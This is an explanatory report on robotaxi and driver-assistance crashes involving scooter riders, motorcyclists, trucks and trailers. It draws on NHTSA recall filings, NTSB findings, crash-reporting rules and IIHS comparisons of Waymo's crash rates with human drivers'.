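On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco. Singh reported for Reuters that the robotaxi was turning at low speed, whereas Zoox told NHTSA that it was stopped. A company statement quoted by Knobloch in *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* helps reconcile the two accounts. According to the statement, the robotaxi had braked to give way partway through a slow turn, so it was stationary when the scooter hit it.

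The rider fell right beside the vehicle. The robotaxi then set off again, finished its turn and stopped. It did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the first collision and declined medical treatment.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a perception error caused the collision. The safety recall concerns what the robotaxi did afterwards. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox wrote, the fault could occur when:

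- the vehicle was stopped, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph)
- a vulnerable road user was lying down
- that person was at "certain locations immediately adjacent to the vehicle".

In rare cases, the vehicle could then drive off "without continuing to detect" the person. The wording implies that the software had detected the person and then lost track of them, as may also have happened with the cat under the Waymo. Unlike in Tempe, the type of road user hardly matters here, since a cyclist or pedestrian who fell in the same place would have been in the same danger. The filing doesn't specify which locations were affected, or whether the sensors couldn't cover them or the software discarded the sensor data.

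Zoox said the risk did not arise at higher speeds and that a moving vehicle was very unlikely to lose track of someone. It also said a separate system detected impacts and alerted its remote staff. The filing does not explain why that system did not stop the robotaxi from moving after the scooter hit it.

The recall covered 270 vehicles, both driverless robotaxis and test cars with human drivers, running software released between August 2024 and 7 May 2025. Zoox estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected for a fleet that shares its software. The count does not measure how often the defect caused a failure.

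Zoox paused its driverless operations after the crash. It had found the cause and written an update by 15 May, installed the update across the fleet on 21 May, and filed the recall the next day. The company said the update improved tracking and did more to stop the vehicle from moving when a vulnerable road user was nearby. The second change could matter more if it lets the car remain stopped based on an earlier detection, but Zoox's statement doesn't explain how it works. The evidence that the update solved the problem comes from Zoox's own simulations and tests.

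### Hard braking near riders: PE24015 and recall 25E019

A year earlier, Zoox had the opposite problem when two of its test vehicles braked hard unnecessarily and motorcycles hit them from behind. Zoox described both crashes in the chronology it gave NHTSA.

In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, a motorcyclist sped up, apparently to overtake a Zoox vehicle, just as it braked hard for a nearby cyclist. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist who was lane-splitting, or riding between lines of traffic, came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed from the left side of the vehicle's lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the car. Both cars had safety drivers, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025), but they did not prevent the crashes.

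Claims Journal (2025) describes the fault behind the Las Vegas braking as an overcautious response to a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the Zoox vehicle's traffic light had just turned green. The motorcyclist did not trigger the braking. In San Francisco, the software reacted to the motorcycle itself. A rider who moves diagonally across the lane behind a car is briefly on a line that passes through the car, so software that extends that line will predict a crash even though the rider intends to go around.

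Braking is a poor response to a threat from behind. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² for one second ends up 3.5 metres further back and almost 16 mph slower than if it had not braked, so the motorcyclist has less space and approaches the car faster.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 10 May 2024 (PE24015). The agency asked Zoox for data on hard braking by its ADS and concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). One did not meet the reporting criteria of the Standing General Order, so anyone relying only on reports filed under that order would have missed it.

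"Contributed" does not mean the software was solely to blame, and the agency's closing summary has no details of how each collision happened. It also omits the number of hard-braking events Zoox recorded and the distance the fleet had driven, so readers can't calculate a rate from it.

Zoox at first argued that neither fault was a safety defect, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences were minor. Two crashes within five days, in a fleet of around 258 vehicles, cast some doubt on the claim that the situations were unlikely, although two crashes so close together could be chance. The company filed recall 25E019 in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position". It had already updated the software in the test vehicles in July 2024 and in the driverless fleet by 7 November. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) also gives the November date.

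Zoox told the agency that neither fault had recurred since 28 April 2024. But the company had introduced temporary restrictions the day after each crash and kept them in place until the software updates arrived, so the restrictions, rather than the new software, may explain the lack of recurrences in the first months.

### Braking too little and braking too much

Uber and Zoox both had to decide how sure a car should be of a hazard before it brakes hard. Uber's software delayed braking in case the hazard was a false alarm, while Zoox's braked for hazards that were not there.

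Suppose the software puts the probability of a real hazard at *p*. Let *M* be the harm expected from failing to brake for a real hazard, and *F* the harm expected from braking hard for a false one. Braking is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake once *p* passes about 5%. A motorcyclist following closely makes a false alarm more dangerous. If a miss is then only four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 20%. These ratios are invented, but they show why a fixed threshold works badly when the right one depends partly on who is behind the car.

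The formula treats braking as all or nothing, but a car can often slow gently while the danger is still uncertain. Had the Uber vehicle begun braking at a mild 2 m/s² 4.2 seconds before impact, it would have reached the woman's crossing point at about 20 mph and 1.3 seconds later than it did. She would have walked nearly 2 metres further by then and might have been clear of the car. Gentle braking is also much less likely than hard braking to surprise a driver behind. But it helps only when the system detects something early, and a car that slowed for every possible hazard would be annoying to ride in and to drive behind.

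Rear-end crashes show why developers worry about unnecessary braking, but they are a poor measure of it. Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in roughly the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed a false alarm. A car can also be hit when it was right to brake. In Denver in August 2026, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, by Waymo's account. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that the human driver received a citation for following too closely. Police may also blame a driver for following too closely when the car in front had no reason to brake.

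Driver-assistance systems have a similar problem, known as phantom braking. The Robot Report notes that a US judge in November 2024 allowed parts of a class action over unexpected braking by Tesla's Autopilot to proceed, and that a German court found the system in a Model 3 defective for the same reason. These cases show that sudden braking is a recognised complaint, but they give little indication of how often scooters or bicycles cause it.

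Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better perception and prediction can reduce both. If Uber's system had tracked the woman properly, it would have had less need for a delay to prevent false alarms. If Zoox's system had recognised lane-splitting, it could have avoided braking unnecessarily without becoming slower to react to real dangers. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Zoox's recall documents show that the updated cars made fewer unnecessary stops, but contain no figures on whether the cars became more likely to miss a rider they should have braked for.

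### Other reported crashes with riders

Most crashes never receive this much scrutiny, and a short official entry can give the wrong impression. One entry from July 2026 records a crash in Miami Beach, Florida, between a Waymo and a cyclist, who went to hospital with serious injuries. According to Waymo's full narrative, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a passenger car making a U-turn hit the cyclist and threw the bicycle into the front of the Waymo, which had already stopped. If that account is accurate, the Waymo's perception played no part in the injury.

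In a San Francisco case, a cyclist is suing Waymo over brain and spinal injuries that she alleges she suffered in a collision with Waymo vehicles blocking a bike lane. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions the lawsuit in a summary of a CNN investigation. The claim, as summarised, concerns where the cars stopped and does not show whether perception failed, since a car can detect every cyclist around it and still endanger them by stopping in their lane.

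CNN also found complaints from San Francisco residents about close calls with cyclists. Waymo was asked about many other kinds of incidents as well, and responded that together they were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Close calls could reveal problems before anyone is hurt, but companies don't have to disclose them as they do crashes. A proposal in Arizona to require companies to report close calls to regulators failed to advance.

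Electric scooters and bicycles are a large part of city traffic in China, so robotaxis there probably encounter their riders constantly. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, said in November 2026 that the safety record of its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, was about ten times as good as human drivers', according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). A single ratio for all crashes can't show how the cars perform around scooters, because a fleet could reach it by avoiding other cars very well while doing no better than human drivers around riders.

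## Investigations and recalls involving trucks, trailers and vehicles that move unexpectedly

A truck is much easier to detect than a cat or a fallen scooter rider because it is large and common in training data. Three safety recalls between 2023 and 2025 followed collisions in which robotaxis detected the vehicle ahead but hit it anyway, because the software predicted its movement incorrectly. In two fatal Tesla crashes, by contrast, the car never reliably recognised the trailer across the road.

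### When a vehicle's heading predicts its path

Wheels roll forwards and backwards but resist sliding sideways, so a car nearly always travels in the direction it is pointing. Software that knows a vehicle's type and heading can rule out most other paths, and it can narrow the choice further by assuming that drivers follow the lane. These assumptions fail in several ordinary situations:

- **Reversing.** The vehicle moves in the opposite direction to its heading. When a truck backs round a corner, its front end also swings sideways.
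- **Wrong-way driving.** The vehicle goes where it is pointing, but against the direction of the lane.
- **Wide turns.** A trailer cuts the corner, so the driver of a long truck may swing left before turning right. If the hitch follows a circle of radius *R* and the trailer's wheels are a distance *L* behind it, the wheels settle on a circle of radius √(*R*² − *L*²). With *R* at 15 metres and *L* at 12, that is 9 metres, so the trailer runs 6 metres inside the tractor. A street corner is too short for the full effect, but the trailer can still sweep across a neighbouring lane.
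- **Overhanging loads.** A ladder or beam sticks out past the body of the truck, so a box drawn around the body is too small. In a turn, whatever extends behind the rear wheels swings outwards.

Articulated vehicles, such as tractor-trailers and bendy buses, have two or more sections joined by pivots, and each section has its own heading. Suppose a truck drives straight at speed *v*, towing a trailer at an angle *θ* to the direction of travel. If *L* is again the distance from the hitch to the trailer's wheels, the angle changes at a rate of −(*v* / *L*) sin *θ*. The minus sign means the trailer swings back into line, and a small angle shrinks by almost two-thirds each time the truck travels *L*.

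In reverse, *v* is negative and the angle grows. Unless the driver keeps correcting it, the trailer folds towards the tractor, which is called jack-knifing. A truck can also jack-knife while moving forwards if its tyres skid. The equation no longer holds in that case because it assumes the wheels do not slide.

### The towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight along a centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup sat at an angle, with one end in the travel lane to the right. A Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had passengers, and Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports no injuries and minor damage.

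According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup did not swing into line because the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned. On a pickup facing backwards, the rearmost axle is the front one, which steers. If those wheels are turned by an angle *δ*, the rate of change of *θ* becomes −(*v* / (*L* cos *δ*)) sin(*θ* + *δ*). The pickup settles at *θ* = −*δ* instead of zero, so with its wheels turned 20 degrees, it stays angled at 20 degrees to the road for as long as the tow truck drives straight.

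The filing gives neither the angle nor the tow truck's speed. For illustration, take 20 degrees and 10 metres per second (22 mph), a pickup 6 metres long and 2 metres wide, and lanes 3.6 metres wide. With the tow truck in the middle of its lane, the far end of the pickup sticks out more than a metre into the robotaxi's lane. Seen from the robotaxi, the pickup's body slants forwards and to the left. Software that expects the pickup to move along its own length will predict that it is leaving the lane:

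| Time from now | Position predicted from the pickup's heading | Position set by the tow truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9.4 m ahead, 3.4 m to the left | 10 m ahead, no sideways movement |
| 2 seconds | 18.8 m ahead, 6.8 m to the left | 20 m ahead, no sideways movement |
| 3 seconds | 28.2 m ahead, 10.3 m to the left | 30 m ahead, no sideways movement |

The two forecasts differ by less than 2 metres in the forward direction. The error is almost all sideways, and the sideways position determines whether the robotaxi's lane is free. The first forecast puts the pickup outside the lane within half a second, but the pickup actually stays in the lane.

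Waymo says its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, but does not say which path the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was facing, as in the table. Or it may have recognised that the pickup was being towed and expected it to swing back behind the tow truck, as trailers normally do. Either mistake would have led the software to expect the lane to clear, which is consistent with a collision at the robotaxi's front left corner.

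A much simpler forecast, that the pickup would keep its measured speed and direction, would have been right. Software can use earlier measurements to correct a wrong label, but they help less if its model of how vehicles move rules out the sideways movement they show.

Waymo called such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare", which is plausible but describes only how often its cars meet one. Two of its cars hit this one, and Waymo doesn't say whether any others passed it safely. The second collision also shows a weakness of fleets that share software, because all the cars have the same flaw and the first crash in Phoenix did not prevent the second.

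Waymo began installing a software update nine days after the crashes and finished on 12 January 2024. In February, after discussing the crashes with NHTSA five times, it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. The filing doesn't describe how the new software handles towed vehicles.

### The articulated bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, nine months before the events in Phoenix, a Cruise robotaxi with no one at the wheel ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The bus had pulled out from a stop in front of the robotaxi and slowed, and the robotaxi braked too late. Its software had relied too heavily on the link between the bus's two sections, whereas the software in Phoenix apparently gave too little weight to the link between two vehicles. Autoblog (2023) puts the robotaxi's speed at about 10 mph and reports moderate damage to its front and no injuries.

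According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), three things had to happen in order for the error to occur. The software first had to detect both sections of the bus. The bus then had to move so that its rear section completely hid the front one, and finally slow down close to the robotaxi within a few seconds. The software then wrongly concluded that the hidden front section was still moving forwards and that the rear section would move with it.

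The software kept using a forecast for the front section of the bus after that section was out of view. Predicting the rear from the front is otherwise reasonable, because the front steers and the rear has to follow. Suppose the bus was moving at 5 metres per second and braked at 2 m/s². It would stop in 2.5 seconds, after 6.25 metres. A constant-speed forecast would put it 12.5 metres ahead by then, so the software would overestimate the clear road in front of the robotaxi by about 6 metres. On the assumptions used above for animals, a car needs less than 3 metres to stop from 10 mph.

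The KitKat case raised the possibility that a car's software had lost track of something its sensors could no longer detect. Cruise's software did keep a record of the front of the bus, but the record was out of date. The software also had the data to correct the error, because the rear section was in plain view and slowing down. Since the two sections are joined, the front must have been slowing too.

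Cruise had released the faulty software as an update on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The company installed a replacement in all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash and four days before it finished its investigation. It concluded from its own evaluation of the replacement that the scenario would not recur. Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023) quotes Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, who called the incident "unique" and said the company did not expect its cars to hit the back of a city bus under any conditions.

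Cruise reported no other collisions from this fault. However, ten weeks without another crash is weak evidence about how often the software made the same error. City buses pull out of stops all day, but a hidden front section together with sudden braking at close range is less common. A car following at a greater distance could have made the same error and still had room to stop.

### The car in the Las Vegas driveway

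An empty Zoox robotaxi hit an ordinary car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Goytia (2025), in *Amazon's Zoox Recalls Robotaxis After Software-Linked Crash*, reports that the car came out of a commercial driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind it. But the driver stopped to give way and stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but couldn't avoid the car. Nobody was hurt, and the damage to both vehicles was minor.

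Uber's system in Tempe planned to steer to the right around a pedestrian it treated as stationary, while she was walking to the right. Zoox's system made the opposite mistake when it steered towards a space it predicted a moving car would vacate.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says that above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a vehicle that edged out of a driveway and then stopped. A driver edging out of a driveway may pull out or wait, and may not have decided yet. No sensor can determine which the driver will do, so the software should have treated both as possible rather than confidently predicting one. Better software could have predicted the path of the pickup in Phoenix, however, because the tow truck determined it.

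The best manoeuvre then depends on how likely the car is to pull out or stop. If it is almost certain to pull out, steering behind it makes sense. If there is a real chance that it will stop, the robotaxi should stay out of the space behind it and slow down early, which helps whether or not the car stops. Zoox doesn't say what probabilities its software assigned.

The filing also doesn't explain why the problem arose only above 40 mph. One likely reason is that a slower car has more time to recover from a wrong prediction. Under the same braking assumptions as before, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 40 mph and 12 metres from 25 mph.

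Zoox took all its driverless cars out of service on the day of the crash. Two days later, after simulations suggested that the fault occurred only at higher speeds, it resumed service in areas where its cars stayed below 40 mph. It identified the cause on 11 April and had updated the whole fleet by 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles, some of which had been running affected software since August 2024.

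The Phoenix, San Francisco and Las Vegas filings are good evidence that each fault existed, since companies have little reason to invent defects, but they are not a reliable guide to how common such faults are. None includes the number of times the cars handled a similar situation successfully. Each filing also followed a crash, so together they leave out errors that ended in a near miss.

### The 2026 investigation of Avride

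A more recent federal investigation concerns Avride, which develops automated vehicles that operate in Texas. NHTSA opened it on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* lists three kinds of behaviour that concerned the agency: changing lanes into other vehicles or their paths, failing to slow for slow or stopped vehicles, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash caused a minor injury.

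It is unclear from the published summary whether any of the vehicles were trucks or had trailers. An object that partly blocks a lane poses a problem like the end of the pickup in Phoenix, but a car can hit such an object for quite different reasons. It may fail to detect the object, underestimate its width or plan a path that passes too close.

Avride filed a recall of 223 vehicles in August 2026. According to the filing, the older software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. That description clearly covers the first group of crashes, but less clearly covers those in which cars failed to slow down for a stopped vehicle ahead. Avride said that incidents had become steadily less frequent per mile driven.

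### Crossing trailers that Tesla's Autopilot missed

In two Florida crashes, the failure was in detection, the first step. Both involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, so the driver was responsible for watching the road.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S going 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. The car went under the side of the trailer, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. Neither he nor the car had braked. The NTSB calculated in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

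The board found that the car's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" as it crossed. The emergency braking was designed to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane. A related feature could brake for an object the camera couldn't classify, but only if the radar also detected it. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. The agency closed its own investigation without finding a defect.

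Almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a crossing trailer in Delray Beach in much the same way, killing the Tesla's driver. It was 6:17 am and not yet light. The truck had rolled past a stop sign and was crossing at about 11 mph, while the Tesla was traveling at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that Autopilot did not slow the car, and that neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated.

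Tesla told investigators that the camera system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and that its detections never matched the radar data. Emergency braking required both sensors to agree. Such a rule prevents false alarms, but it also allows one sensor's failure to prevent emergency braking. Tesla added that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. The trailer's lower edge was 1.1 metres above the road, which left a wide gap under a long, flat side. The board did not establish whether the trailer's shape caused the system to fail.

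Security footage shows that the truck began to cross a little under four seconds before the crash. On the assumptions used above, a car needs about 77 metres to stop from 69 mph, and at that speed it covers the distance in 2.5 seconds. A system that recognised the truck within the first second could probably have stopped, and one that reacted later could have made the impact less severe. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

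### What the safety board found about driver attention

The Williston driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of his 37 minutes on Autopilot, according to *NTSB*, an EHS Today article on the board's findings.

In Delray Beach, the driver switched on the steering function 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Autopilot gave no warning because at 69 mph it waited about 25 seconds before giving one, during which the car would have travelled about 770 metres. Force on the wheel is also only a rough measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

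The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting drivers disengage from driving and use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that the system was for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but the software worked on any road with adequate lane markings. The Delray Beach highway had 34 side roads and driveways within five miles.

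After Williston, the board had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Only Tesla did not officially respond. In a separate investigation, Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where it is safe to use. But the board noted that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods, which weakens that argument.

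Trucks often crossed that road. Heavy trucks made up 6.4% of its traffic, and guards at the farm beside it estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used the entrance each day. The system failed in a common situation that its designers had not covered. The cars involved are now old, so their record is weak evidence of how current Teslas or robotaxis handle trailers.

The crashes show why a missed detection can be so dangerous, because the car hits the obstacle at full speed. In the three robotaxi recalls, the cars were braking or moving only slightly faster than the vehicle they hit. But that difference also reflects the roads, since a wrong prediction about a crossing truck could be just as deadly if the car were traveling at 70 mph.

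### Stopped vehicles struck by trucks and trailers

An automated vehicle can also detect a truck, stop for it and still be hit. On 8 November 2017, a small driverless shuttle in Las Vegas was on its first day of carrying passengers when a delivery truck began backing into an alley ahead of it. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* reports that the shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres, tracked it continuously and had almost stopped about 3 metres away when the attendant pressed an emergency stop button. Eleven seconds later, the truck's right front tyre hit the shuttle.

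The manufacturer, Navya, had programmed the shuttle to stop 3 metres from any obstacle in its path. That works for a parked car, but the front of a truck swings sideways as the driver backs round a corner. The shuttle had based its gap on where the truck was and had not allowed for this swing.

The truck driver said he had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He then looked left and waited for a pedestrian. Police cited him for improper backing. The attendant and passengers waved at him. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the hand-held controller that could move it or sound its horn was in a storage compartment. KNPR's *Feds* (2019) reports that the board counted the lack of quick access to the controller as a contributing factor.

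The shuttle's perception worked and the truck driver was probably most at fault, but a human driver would have had 11 seconds to honk or back up. Keolis, which operated the shuttle, later told attendants to keep the controller within reach throughout each trip.

In October 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta met a pickup and trailer coming the wrong way along a one-way street. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced by The Machine Record, the robotaxi was finishing a left turn into the street and stopped to give way. The pickup stopped beside it on the left. As the pickup then turned right, the left side of the trailer hit the left side of the stationary robotaxi. The passenger went to hospital with "alleged minor injuries".

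Tail swing may explain how the trailer made contact with the robotaxi even though the pickup was turning away from it. If a trailer extends 2 metres behind its wheels and its outer side turns on a circle with a radius of 6 metres, its rear corner can swing outwards by about 30 centimetres. It is unclear from the report which part of the trailer made contact, how much room the robotaxi had left or whether it could have backed away.

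## How often fleet crash records show these failures

Individual crashes show how a car can miss an animal or mispredict a truck, but not how often this happens. To estimate the rate, researchers need a fleet's crash count, the distance it drove, and a comparable figure for human drivers. In the United States, the count comes from crash reports filed under the Standing General Order, and Waymo is the only robotaxi operator that regularly publishes its mileage. There is often no human figure, especially for crashes involving animals or scooters.

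### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must also report a crash if its vehicle contributed, or allegedly contributed, without making contact. The rule applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a late human takeover does not remove a crash from the record. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a web copy of a filing from May 2024, records a crash in which a test driver switched a Waymo to manual control shortly before it hit a raccoon at a listed 61 mph.

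Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user. For an automated driving system (ADS), the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly, but the monthly report doesn't cover driver-assistance crashes.

Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash, however slight. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) describes the narrower rule that replaced this one. Companies must now report a crash with minor damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report it only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something, rather than being struck. The table applies the old and new rules to four crashes in which nobody goes to hospital, no airbag deploys and no vehicle needs towing.

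| Crash | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| An ADS vehicle hits a scooter rider | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| An ADS vehicle hits a dog, damage under $1,000 | Monthly report | Monthly report |
| A truck backs into an ADS vehicle, damage under $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| A car on driver assistance hits a dog | No report | No report |

The amendment therefore affects reports of backing crashes more than reports of animal crashes. The number of reported backing crashes should fall after June 2025 even if drivers back into robotaxis as often as before.

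The order limits the term "vulnerable road user" to people, so Waymo could report KitKat's death in its monthly batch. A company may not have to report hitting a wild animal if the car is undamaged, because the monthly category requires property damage and a wild animal, unlike a pet, is not somebody's property. Waymo's filings since the amendment fit this reading. The two that involve wild animals, a raccoon and a deer, both describe a car that needed towing, while the other animal filings concern cats, dogs or unspecified "domestic animals".

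The company also has to find out about the strike. If a car of mass *M* hits an animal of mass *m* at speed *v* and the two move off together, the car slows by *vm* / (*M* + *m*). A 2,200-kilogram car that hits a 4.5-kilogram cat at 35 mph slows by about 0.07 mph. Waymo (2025) examined three of its own small-animal crashes and judged that each involved a change in speed of less than 1 mph. Passengers may feel a bump, but robotaxis often drive empty, and an empty car could probably hit a small animal at night without anyone at the company noticing.

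### Why a report shows neither fault nor a perception failure

Companies must file a crash report whether or not they have verified the information or agree with it, according to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Waymo, for example, had to report the Miami Beach crash although another car had hit the cyclist. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes and judged that the automated vehicle was the main contributor in 52 and possibly in another 25, together about 10% of the crashes. The real share may be higher because companies wrote the narratives.

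The published data also don't identify perception failures. They include the vehicle's speed, the road type, the weather and what the vehicle hit, but not what its software detected or predicted. A crash narrative can omit that an animal came from behind a parked car.

Raw totals are also misleading because they count some incidents more than once. The May 2023 crash in which a Waymo killed a dog in San Francisco appears twice, because both Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that handled its test drivers, filed a report. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records and found only 977 separate incidents. NHTSA warned that the number of reports in this earlier data "is not a meaningful safety metric". The new order removes most duplicate reporting.

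The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so a growing fleet can look less safe over time even when it isn't. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell.

### Animals and backing vehicles in NHTSA's analysis

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's breakdown of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Light vehicles such as cars and vans accounted for 1,437 of them. Analysts read the narratives and assigned each crash a type.

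In 144 of the light-vehicle crashes, the vehicle ran forwards into something and no other moving vehicle was involved. It hit a pedestrian or an animal in 21 of these, but the two share a crash code, so the analysis doesn't show how many were animals. Waymo reported at least ten animal strikes during those four years. Animals could make up nearly half of the 21, or fewer if the analysts put animals that ran into the side of a car in another group. Even if all 21 were animals, they would be only 1.5% of the light-vehicle crashes.

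Backing vehicles appear much more often. In 191 of the 287 crashes that Wiacek labels "miscellaneous", another vehicle or object backed into the automated one. Those 191 crashes make up 13% of all the light-vehicle crashes, and 163 of them involved an automated vehicle with no safety driver on board. The automated vehicle backed into another vehicle in only 10 cases.

The reversing drivers were probably mostly to blame for these crashes. But some of the automated vehicles may have stopped too close or had time to move away, like the shuttle in Las Vegas. Wiacek's summary doesn't show how often that happened, or how many of the reversing vehicles were trucks. It also has no category for towed vehicles, wide turns or wrong-way driving, so nobody can use it to count errors like the ones that led to the three robotaxi recalls.

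### Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers'

Teoh and colleagues work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation. Their main difficulty was that human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

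To make the two sets of data comparable, the researchers removed duplicates, crashes on private property, crashes during manual driving and events that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. This left 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%.

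Only Waymo's crash rate could be compared with that of human drivers, because no other company published its mileage. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

Waymo's reduction relative to the human crash rate ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was slightly higher but based on only two crashes. The overall result holds after accounting for how much Waymo drove in each city. At each city's human crash rate, human drivers would have had about 190 crashes over the same mileage, while Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer.

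This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often overall, although it relies on subjective judgments about narratives that often lack detail. The evidence is much weaker for unusual road users, because so few of the crashes involved them. The table includes micromobility devices, such as e-scooters. A ratio below 1 means Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

| Crash involving | All reported crashes, all companies | Possibly police-reportable | Of these, driverless Waymos | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
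|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 39 | 6 | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclist | 20 | 5 | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |
| Micromobility user | 10 | 4 | 0 | No human figure |
| Backing vehicle | 94 | 7 | 1 | 0.38 (0.05 to 2.69) |

All four intervals include 1, so none of these ratios shows a clear difference from human drivers. The cyclist ratio is above 1 because Waymo had three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 2.5 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's ratio would have been 0.79. The interval is consistent with Waymo having anywhere from 62% fewer cyclist crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many.

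There is no ratio for scooters because police databases don't identify micromobility devices. The researchers' tables of driverless Waymo and Cruise crashes contain no police-reportable crash with a micromobility user. The full sample includes four such crashes, all apparently with a driver on board.

### What zero scooter crashes can show

A fleet with no recorded crashes of a certain type may still be at risk of them. Suppose these crashes occur independently at a true rate of *r* per million miles, and the fleet drives *m* million miles. The chance of seeing none is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* = −ln(0.05), or about 3. Any rate above 3/*m* would therefore have produced at least one crash more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

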